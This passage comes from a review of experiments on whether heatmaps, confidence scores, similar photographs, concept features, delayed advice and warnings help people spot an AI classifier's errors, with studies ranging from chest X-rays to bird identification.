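This evidence is limited because the AI was wrong on only 5 of the 200 boards, according to the supplement to the preprint by Senoner and colleagues. Going by the percentages, workers with heatmaps accepted 4 of the 130 wrong suggestions they saw, and workers without them accepted 15 of 110. The two groups clearly differed, but five other errors might have been easier or harder to catch.

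### What the workers could check

The factory's heatmaps differed from most of the maps discussed so far. The AI had learned only from photographs of faultless boards, and its score measured how closely a new photograph resembled them. A bright patch on the heatmap meant that this part of the board didn't look like the same part of a good board.

A worker could test that by looking at the same spot in the reference photograph. She could see whether a component was missing or the patch came from dust or a change in the lighting, which Senoner and colleagues mention as causes of AI errors. She didn't have to search the whole board because the heatmap showed her where to look, and she could use the reference photograph to judge what she found.

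The heatmaps may even have helped with the two defects the AI missed. A small defect might barely lower the score for the whole board but still show up as a bright patch. Most classifiers, by contrast, produce a nearly empty map for an object they miss.

Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with online workers who had no experience of inspecting circuit boards. Heatmaps raised these workers' balanced accuracy by 6.3 points and their detection of defects by 11.3, compared with 7.7 and 11.0 for the factory workers. Expertise evidently mattered little here, although the researchers had expected the online workers to benefit less because they lacked the knowledge to use an explanation. This is the best result in the literature for lay people looking at unfamiliar images. I suspect much of the improvement came from the reference photograph, but the researchers didn't test heatmaps without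 it.

### Lung lesions

In the second experiment, 113 American radiologists each judged whether 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. Seven of the X-rays did. The AI was an older convolutional network, the heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, and the radiologists had no reference image. The figures below for X-rays without a lesion are calculated from the published averages.

| | AI alone | Radiologists with score | Radiologists with score and heatmap |
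|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 82.2% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| X-rays with lesions identified | 71.4% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Clear X-rays judged clear | 93.0% | 67.8% | 77.2% |
| Right advice accepted | | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice rejected | | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy rose by 4.7 points with heatmaps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). The whole gain came from fewer false alarms, and the heatmaps did not help radiologists find lesions. Of the 43 clear X-rays, the average radiologist reported a lesion on about 14 without heatmaps and about 10 with them. In the retina experiment by Sayres and colleagues, heatmaps led to more false alarms for healthy patients.

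The radiologists also became more willing to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Their sensitivity rose only from about 0.8 to 0.9, so much of the gain may have come from following a fairly good AI more often. Senoner and colleagues write that heatmaps made experts more likely to overrule wrong predictions, but this was true only of the factory workers. The radiologists overruled wrong predictions less often, but this is weak evidence of harm because the AI again made only five errors and the drop amounts to about a third of an X-ray per person.

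Whether the radiologists beat the AI depends on the measure. With heatmaps, they had slightly higher balanced accuracy than the AI, but they got about 79% of the X-rays right and the AI got 90%. The average radiologist missed 1.3 fewer lesions than the AI and raised 6.8 more false alarms. That is a better result if a missed lesion is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm, which is plausible. But lung nodules appear on roughly one chest X-ray in 500 in ordinary practice, compared with one in seven in the study, so false alarms would matter much more there.

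### How a highlight changes the search

Eye tracking can show what people do with a highlight, which accuracy figures don't. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, tracked people's eyes during a simulated factory inspection. In the first of two experiments, 30 people looked at photographs of a mould holding 81 chocolate bars and decided whether any bar was faulty. In trials with AI, a message first gave the AI's verdict, "faulty" or "okay", and in half of these trials a red box also marked the supposed fault. The researchers wrote the verdicts and placed the boxes by hand instead of using a real AI, so that they could control each type of error.

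The faults were tiny, but the bars were otherwise uniform and participants had seen enlarged examples of each fault, so finding a fault was harder than interpreting it.

With the boxes, people took 1.6 seconds per mould instead of 1.9 and made errors on 8.7% of moulds instead of 14.3%, or about five fewer errors in 90 moulds. The benefit came from faults that the box marked correctly. Someone who is told that a mould is faulty but can't find the fault has to decide whether to trust the AI or their own inspection. Müller and colleagues cite earlier research in which people often contradicted correct verdicts of this kind. A correctly placed box lets people quickly see the fault for themselves.

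In one in ten trials, the AI correctly called the mould faulty, but the box marked an intact bar instead of the real fault. People made more errors in these trials with the box than without it. They spent less time searching the rest of the mould and looked at the real fault less often. *How does correct and incorrect explainable artificial intelligence affect visual search?* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld) describes how people often checked the marked bar, saw that it was intact, and then failed to search the rest of the image.

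These people checked the highlighted area, correctly found nothing wrong there, and so rejected the AI's answer, which was right. They weren't trusting the AI blindly, or they would have accepted it. The radiographers who lost accuracy after seeing a map may have reasoned the same way.

Müller and colleagues also report that people who are used to having targets marked can overlook the ones that a system misses. They describe a paradox in research on visual cues, which goes back about three decades: whatever makes cues more helpful also tends to make their errors more harmful. In one study of radiological images, complete circles around suspicious areas helped readers find tumours inside them more than broken circles did, but readers then missed more tumours outside. Cues also help more, and their errors do more harm, when the cues are reliable or the task is difficult.

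The overall benefit in the chocolate experiment therefore depends on how often the boxes were right. The boxes marked a real fault 42 times for every 9 times they were misplaced. Computed maps may be much less accurate, as Grad-CAM was with medical devices in the chest X-ray benchmark described earlier.

### When a harder task makes an explanation more useful

In the biography experiment by Zhang and colleagues, highlights lost their advantage as the cases became harder. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) found that with mazes, highlights gained an advantage as the task became harder. Participants had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only this suggestion, and others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the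 maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

The first study had 340 participants and used mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 and 50 by 50 squares. The highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance in the small and medium mazes, but in the large ones it reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate.

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between effort and benefit. People can accept the AI's answer without effort, or they can work to check it. In a small maze, solving it is about as easy as checking the path, so the path saves little effort. In a large maze, solving takes a long time, but following a coloured line and looking for a broken wall is still fairly easy.

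Their other studies support this account:

- When the AI gave its path in words ("left, up, right"), over-reliance was no lower than with no explanation. The words contained the same route but took much more effort to check.
- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version.
- When a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent, people accepted fewer wrong answers.
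- When people could give up part of their payment to see the highlighted path, they gave up more for it in medium mazes than in easy ones.

The expected earnings from checking can explain the effect of the bonus. If someone expects the AI to be wrong on one maze in five, checking its answer can earn them at most 10 cents on average with the large bonus. With the small bonus, it can earn them at most a fifth of a cent on average, which many people would consider too little for a tedious check.

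The two experiments found different effects of difficulty because they varied different kinds of it. A larger maze takes more effort to solve, but people can see that a line crosses a wall without any new knowledge. The hard biographies were ambiguous, and highlighting a word didn't resolve the ambiguity. The volunteer with the finch could study the highlighted head for an hour, with a large bonus at stake, and still not know the species.

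The mazes were also an ideal case. The AI's path went through a wall only when its answer was wrong, and always did then, so anyone who checked the path carefully could be certain whether the answer was right. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that highlights in image classification give much less complete information, and they leave open whether their results apply there.

### Teaching people to see the difference

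If the volunteer lacks knowledge, a saliency map might help her learn. In a lesson, unlike in a decision, the label comes from someone who knows the answer, so she can accept "purple finch" as correct and use the highlighting to find the features that go with it.

*Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues, 2018) describes a teaching system that highlights the parts of an image responsible for its category, as well as naming the category, which is all that ordinary teaching programs do. The system also models how the learner takes in this extra information. On difficult categorisation tasks, people taught this way did better on average in the final test than people taught with existing methods.

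Just working with an AI doesn't seem to teach people much. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) had 1,200 participants do one task without AI, a second with it and a third without it. They were more accurate when they had help, but did no better in the third task than in the first. Showing explanations with the AI's predictions had no noticeable further benefit, either during the second task or afterwards.

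The two results are compatible, because people shown an AI's answer can copy it without learning why it is right, whereas the teaching system was designed to prepare people for a test. The studies differ in too many other ways to show which part of the teaching mattered. Still, they suggest that survey organizers who want to build their volunteers' skills should give them lessons with checked photographs rather than rely on heatmaps on their daily sightings. A volunteer who learned to notice the pale stripe could then judge sightings independently, with or without a map.

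### Finding out what a model relies on

The other promising use is auditing, an AI-focused task in which an engineer looks for spurious cues. These are features that correlate with the right answer in the training data but have no real connection to it, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. Saliency maps can reveal some of these cues, as they did with the snow behind the wolves.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the auditor doesn't know which cue to look for. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of training images so that the model learned to rely on that cue. They confirmed this by adding the cue to other images and checking that the model's answer changed. They also trained clean models that ignored the cues.

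For the tag, they compared each map with an ideal map that marked only the tag. They scored similarity on a scale where 1 means identical, and treated values above 0.75 as high. The ranges cover plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation.

| Tagged images | Model relies on the tag | Model ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 |
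| Dog photographs | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 |

An auditor who suspects that a model relies on the tag can therefore see the tag highlighted in the map. But the maps also highlight the tag considerably when the model ignores it. On the dog photographs, the clean model's plain gradient map resembled the ideal map slightly more than the flawed model's did (0.76 against 0.71). This agrees with the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, in which maps highlighted whatever stood out in the image. The methods performed poorly on the blurred background even when the researchers knew it was there.

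An auditor who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of flawed and clean models on such images and concluded that the maps would not reveal the problem. Their figures are less decisive, because the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four methods. But an auditor usually has no clean copy of the model to compare against, and a difference on an untagged image doesn't show that a tag is the cause. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure how well explanations reveal unknown cues, and reaches a more optimistic conclusion about some of them.

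Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how strongly they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without explanations, the median rating for the flawed model was 4. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, whether or not participants had been warned about possible spurious cues. The maps raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the model. Only one group gave a lower median rating, 2. These participants had received the warning and used a different kind of explanation, which scores how much a model depends on a concept the user names in advance.

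False alarms matter less when an engineer audits a model than when a doctor diagnoses a patient, because the engineer can test a suspicion. If the saliency map highlights a tag on an X-ray, she can paste the tag onto other X-rays and see whether the model's answers change, as the researchers did. A doctor can't use this test to settle a question about one patient's X-ray.

### What the successful tasks have in common

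In these successes, people had a clear way to use the highlighted area. Factory workers compared it with a good board, chocolate inspectors could recognise a fault when they saw one, and maze solvers checked whether the path crossed a wall. Learners already had the correct label, and engineers can test a suspected cue on more images. The radiologists fit this pattern less well, because their gain came partly from agreeing more with the AI.

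For highlighting to help, the evidence also has to be in a particular place and hard to find without help. The highlights have to be right most of the time, and people have to keep searching when they find nothing in a highlighted area.

A doctor looking for a hairline fracture may meet these conditions if the map is precise enough and she can recognise a crack when she looks straight at it, but the volunteer doesn't meet them with a heatmap alone.

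## Other ways to help people notice AI errors

Other aids could give the volunteer information that a heatmap doesn't. A confidence score could show her how likely the program's label is to be wrong, and labelled photographs or named features could teach her how a purple finch differs from a house finch. Researchers have also tried changing when people see the advice and warning them that it may be wrong.

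### Confidence scores

A confidence score is the program's estimate of the chance that its label is right, usually the softmax probability of the top class. Some displays list a probability for every answer, such as 60% for purple finch and 40% for house finch, so the viewer can also see which label came second.

A program's confidence score is useful only if it matches how often the program is right. A program is calibrated if about 60% of the labels it gives with 60% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level.

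| Confidence displayed | Labels | Right, program A | Right, program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 95 | 80 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 75 |

Program A is perfectly calibrated, while program B is off by 15 percentage points in both rows. Researchers summarise such gaps as the expected calibration error. They sort labels into groups by confidence and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

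$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of labels in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. The error is 0 for program A and 0.15 for program B. A volunteer who distrusted program B's 60% labels would be distrusting labels almost as reliable as its other labels.

Calibration alone isn't enough to help people pick out errors. A program that displayed 77.5% beside all 200 labels would also be perfectly calibrated, but the correct and incorrect labels would all have the same score. Even with a good score, people can't pick out every error. Program A is wrong on five of the 100 labels it gives with 95% confidence, and those five have the same score as the other 95.

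In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (2023), Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers asked 135 people to identify noisy photographs of everyday things, first alone and then with advice from one of three older classifiers. About half saw only the classifier's top answer. The rest saw all 16 possible answers shaded green, with darker shades for higher confidence. Everyone learned the right answer after each photograph.

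| Classifier | Effect of shading on odds of a correct final answer | Effect on odds of changing the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than people | −23% | +56% |
| About as good as people | No clear effect | +41% |
| Better than people | +14% | −30% |

With the worst classifier, the shading led people to change more answers and get fewer right. That classifier also had the highest calibration error, so its dark shades may have misled people, but Tejeda Lemus and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of poor calibration and poor accuracy. With the best classifier, the shading led people to change fewer answers and get more right, which suggests they chose better when to follow its advice. The researchers didn't report results separately for right and wrong advice, so we don't know how many more errors people caught.

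### Probabilities, heatmaps and written explanations

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated right from wrong advice on two kinds of task. In the visual task, a hundred university students, split into five groups of 20, each attempted ten hard puzzles that involved choosing which of eight pictures completed a pattern. The AI was right on six of the puzzles. Students scored 24.6% without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it. Adding an occlusion heatmap, a written explanation or the probability of each answer made no significant difference.

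Students who saw probabilities corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors, the highest rate of any group, and students who saw written explanations corrected 16.2%, the lowest. Correcting an error meant rejecting the AI's answer and picking the right picture. The differences between groups were not quite statistically significant ($p = 0.055$). They may also be due to the AI used rather than the display, because a specialised puzzle-solving network produced the heatmaps and probabilities, while a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote the explanations.

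In a smaller study with the same kind of puzzle, 27 students answered alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation, either a heatmap or text. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, even though their accuracy did not improve.

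The results differed for logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Eighty students each answered ten questions with advice from ChatGPT-5, which was again right on six.

| What students saw | Right advice accepted | Errors corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and AI's written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
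| Answer and expert's written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People who saw the AI's explanations followed its correct advice more often and corrected more of its errors, and they were the only group to exceed the AI's 60% accuracy. The paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and error correction, so one set is probably a copying error, but separate pairwise tests support the gain in accuracy. Showing people the AI's probabilities helped little, perhaps because the AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers.

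When an AI explains its answer to a logic question in writing, the reader can check each step against the question, which is close to what Fok and Weld call verification. Doctors reading chest X-rays had no written question to check the explanations against, and in the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, written explanations made them more likely to accept wrong advice. A sentence about the finch's eye stripe would help the volunteer only if she could see the stripe and had reason to believe it mattered.

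### Similar photographs

Photographs of other finches could give the volunteer some of that knowledge. The software searches its labeled training images and shows the closest matches from the species it has named, so she can compare them with her bird. Because people, not the model, supplied the labels, these photographs provide information about the species that a map computed from the model can't.

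*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) tested this idea on 200 bird species. Its basic program finds the 20 training photographs most similar overall to the input, answers with the most common species among them, and shows up to five photographs of that species.

Another program also shows which parts of the images match. It starts with the 50 most similar photographs and divides each image into a 7-by-7 grid of patches. It then finds matching patches, such as the heads of two birds, re-ranks the photographs by their five best-matching pairs, and draws boxes around those pairs. Like a heatmap, the boxes show people where to look, but they also give people a matching patch of a labelled bird to compare.

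About 60 lay people used each display, and half of the labels they judged were wrong. In the table, the 96.3% and the accuracies at the program's usual error rate are calculated from the published figures.

| Display | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Accuracy in the experiment | Accuracy at the usual error rate | Accuracy from accepting every label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No similar photographs | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% | 83.0% | 85.8% |
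| Similar photographs | 96.3% | 33.2% | 64.8% | 87.1% | 85.5% |
| Similar photographs with matched regions | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% | 80.5% | 83.3% |

Matched regions helped people reject wrong labels. The boxes themselves seem to have helped, because people who saw the same photographs without boxes scored only 65.7%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that boxes on the background also made people doubt the AI.

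The basic display made people accept more labels, both right and wrong, as similar photographs had in the dog-breed experiment. This makes sense because the software picks photographs that resemble the new one. If it mislabels a house finch as a purple finch, it shows the purple finches that look most like that house finch.

But people who saw matched regions also rejected more correct labels, sometimes because a distinguishing feature, such as the stripes on a sparrow's belly, was hidden in the new photograph. In ordinary use, where about five in six labels would be correct, these wrong rejections would outweigh the extra errors caught. People would score about 80.5%, less than if they accepted every label, while people with the basic display would do slightly better than that. The best display for catching errors is therefore not the best for total accuracy. Each display had its own classifier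 and test images, so small differences between the rows mean little.

All these displays show only the species the AI has named. The volunteer might accept "purple finch" because her bird looks like the purple finches on the screen, even though it looks more like a house finch. *PCNN* (2023) instead selects photographs similar to the input from the classes the AI rates as probable, and reports that this makes both AI and people more accurate at fine-grained classification.

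Similar photographs can also help people foresee a classifier's mistakes. In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) showed people labelled images and asked whether a classifier would label each one correctly. People predicted this better when they also saw the images most similar to it in the classifier's internal features. However, there were signs that these neighbours changed how people classified the image themselves. Someone with a weak independent view may therefore give up the opinion that would have led her to question the AI.

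### Named features and concept images

Concept-based explanations describe or illustrate what the model found, such as a striped chest, while a saliency map shows only where. In a concept bottleneck model, the model first predicts whether each feature on a short list is present, then calculates the label from those predictions alone. A viewer who doesn't know the species may still be able to see whether the chest is striped. If the model has missed the stripes, she can mark that feature as present and see whether the label changes.

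*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested such models with 705 people in two experiments. One used photographs of two similar sparrows and six features, such as "white throat". The other used emails that might be fraudulent, with vaguer features such as "time pressure". Each person judged ten items, and the AI was right on eight.

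People classified 76% of the emails correctly without help, 81% with the AI's label, and 83% when they also saw the features, whether or not they could change them. The 2-point gain from the features could be due to chance. But on emails that the AI got wrong, people who saw features they could not change classified 68% correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label ($p = 0.047$).

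Bogani and colleagues conclude from both experiments that these models work better than the label alone only when people find the task difficult, can easily identify the features, and actively change them. The finch example might meet these conditions if the pale stripe is on the list and visible in the photograph. But people chose whether to change any features, so those who did may simply have been more careful.

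Other systems illustrate a concept with pictures instead of naming it. They select parts of other images that activate the model similarly, and the viewer has to work out what the pictures have in common. In an experiment from *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025), 33 people rated a simulated AI that judged whether scenes of people near railway tracks were dangerous. Each scene came with a heatmap over the person and five concept pictures.

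| What the five concept pictures showed | Average rating of the AI (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Same action and same relation to the tracks | 62.8 |
| Various actions, same relation to the tracks | 54.8 |
| The same wrong action, same relation to the tracks | 56.6 |
| Same action, various relations to the tracks | 39.9 |
| Only a surface feature in common, such as clothing | 31.9 |

Participants noticed when the AI seemed to ignore where the person was in relation to the tracks. But they gave similar ratings to an AI that had sensibly generalised across actions and one that consistently misidentified the action.

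In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) examined an irrelevant feature, the background. If every concept picture has the same background as the original, the AI may be relying on the background and could fail on other backgrounds. A video warned the 59 participants that too much similarity was a bad sign. They still rated the AI about the same whether the background stayed constant (55.0) or varied (53.6), and only five clearly preferred it to vary. The researchers suggest that participants answered an easier question, whether the pictures showed the things that matter for danger.

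In both railway experiments, participants said whether they agreed with the AI before they saw the concept pictures, so we can't tell from the results whether such pictures help people reject wrong advice. The results suggest that people can see what the pictures show without recognising a flaw in the model.

### Similarity ratings and the timing of advice

Other researchers tested simpler changes in face matching, where people decide whether two photographs show the same person. Their AI, Facenet, scores how similar two faces are and calls them a match if the score is above 60%. Unlike a saliency map or the answer alone, the score shows how close the decision was.

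In one experiment in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, 75 people judged 160 pairs of faces, half of them with this score beside the AI's answer. The score raised accuracy by 1.13 percentage points. It helped when the AI was right but didn't help people reject the AI's wrong answers, and it made them more certain of their decisions.

Most of the AI's errors had scores close to the cut-off, so the scores could have helped people notice them. But people can mistake similarity for confidence. A score of 62% looks like moderate support for a match but barely supports one, while a score of 25% looks weak but strongly supports a mismatch. In a later experiment in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) explained the 60% cut-off to participants, but the scores still brought no clear benefit.

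The researchers also varied when people saw the AI's answer, which was right for 92.5% of the pairs. In one experiment, 80 people saw it only if they requested it. They did so for 26.5% of the pairs, and then tended to follow it whether it was right or wrong. By not asking, they avoided some wrong advice but also missed some right advice. Their overall accuracy didn't change significantly.

In another experiment, 86 people gave their own answer first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. The table converts the published percentages into results per 1,000 pairs.

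| | Advice shown with the faces | Advice shown only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, person finally right | 869 | 885 |
| AI right, person finally wrong | 56 | 40 |
| AI wrong, person finally right | 54 | 47 |
| AI wrong, person finally wrong | 21 | 28 |

In Kokje and colleagues' study, when the AI's advice was delayed, people ended up rejecting its right answers less often than when they saw the advice from the start, and sharing its wrong answers more often. The paper concludes the reverse, that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but also leads people to reject more right advice. People did resist the AI after a disagreement, keeping 84% of their right answers when it was wrong and 41% of their wrong answers when it was right.

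This is because nothing appeared on the screen when the person and the AI made the same mistake, which happened on 19 of the 28 pairs in the last row. People saw the AI's wrong answer and switched to it on only nine pairs. Overall accuracy was 93.2% when advice appeared only after a disagreement and about 92.3% when it appeared from the start, which isn't a significant difference.

Delayed advice also depends on people's first answers being better than guesses. These people's first answers were right about 88% of the time. The volunteer would be guessing, so the program would be no more likely than usual to be wrong when it disagreed with the volunteer.

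### Telling people to be sceptical

A warning is easier to provide than any of these displays. Peters and Scharlau (2025) of Paderborn University tested one in *Interacting with fallible AI*. Their 131 participants either sorted abstract shapes or judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated, working alone in one session and with a simulated AI in the next. The AI's accuracy started at about 90%, fell steadily to 45%, and then recovered. The researchers told some participants to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The others received neutral instructions, which also mentioned that errors were possible.

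The researchers measured how much the AI changed people's sensitivity, which here means how well they told the two kinds of picture apart.

| Change in sensitivity with AI | Neutral instructions | Sceptical instructions |
|---|---|---|
| All advice | +0.89 | +0.85 |
| Right advice | +1.5 | +1.4 |
| Wrong advice | −0.68 | −0.64 |

Instructions to be sceptical slightly reduced the benefit of correct advice. Any protection against incorrect advice was too small to distinguish from chance. The overall loss was also small, and the pattern varied across the four versions of the experiment.

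A general warning doesn't identify which answers are wrong. Participants reported less trust after the AI began to deteriorate, so they noticed the change. Yet across the whole experiment they accepted 45% of its wrong answers, and the warning made no difference to how often they followed the AI.

### Options for someone who can't judge the image

The volunteer could accept every label, overrule the doubtful ones or send them to an expert. The results depend on the confidence score, as Programs A and B from the calibration example show. The table is based on the assumption that there are two possible species and that the expert is right 90% of the time, whichever cases she receives.

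| What happens to the 200 labels | Correct, program A | Correct, program B |
|---|---|---|
| The volunteer accepts them all | 155 | 155 |
| She picks the other species when confidence is 60% | 135 | 105 |
| An expert judges the 100 with 60% confidence | 185 | 170 |
| An expert judges 100 chosen at random | about 168 | about 168 |

As with the diffuse maps earlier, overruling the doubtful labels lowers the total number correct, because most of them are right. Sending labels to the expert helps with both programs, but using program B's score to choose which ones to send is barely better than choosing at random.

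Accuracy can depend on whether people or the AI decide the difficult cases. Nguyen and colleagues calculated what would happen if the AI decided the images it was most confident about and lay people decided the rest. For everyday objects, this arrangement beat the AI alone by 2.1 percentage points on average. For birds, the average gain was 0.02 points.

Cohen and colleagues did a similar calculation for their puzzles. Their rule used the AI's answer when its top probability was well above the second-highest, and the student's answer otherwise. It scored 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when students made every decision themselves while seeing the probabilities. The rule accepted more of the AI's right answers (95.0% instead of 75.8%) but corrected slightly fewer of its errors (31.2% instead of 37.5%). They applied the rule to answers they had already collected, so it still needs a test with new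 people.

If the survey has no expert, the volunteer will usually get the most records right by accepting the labels. She could enter just "finch" when confidence is low, if a wrong record would do more harm than a vague one. Photographs of both species, or a list of features she can check, might help her form her own view. Delayed advice and warnings are less promising because they rely on her already having a view of her own.

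None of these choices deals with the five errors that program A makes with 95% confidence, because the volunteer has no reason to send those labels to anyone. To learn how common such errors are, the survey's organizers would need an expert to check a random sample of the confident labels too.
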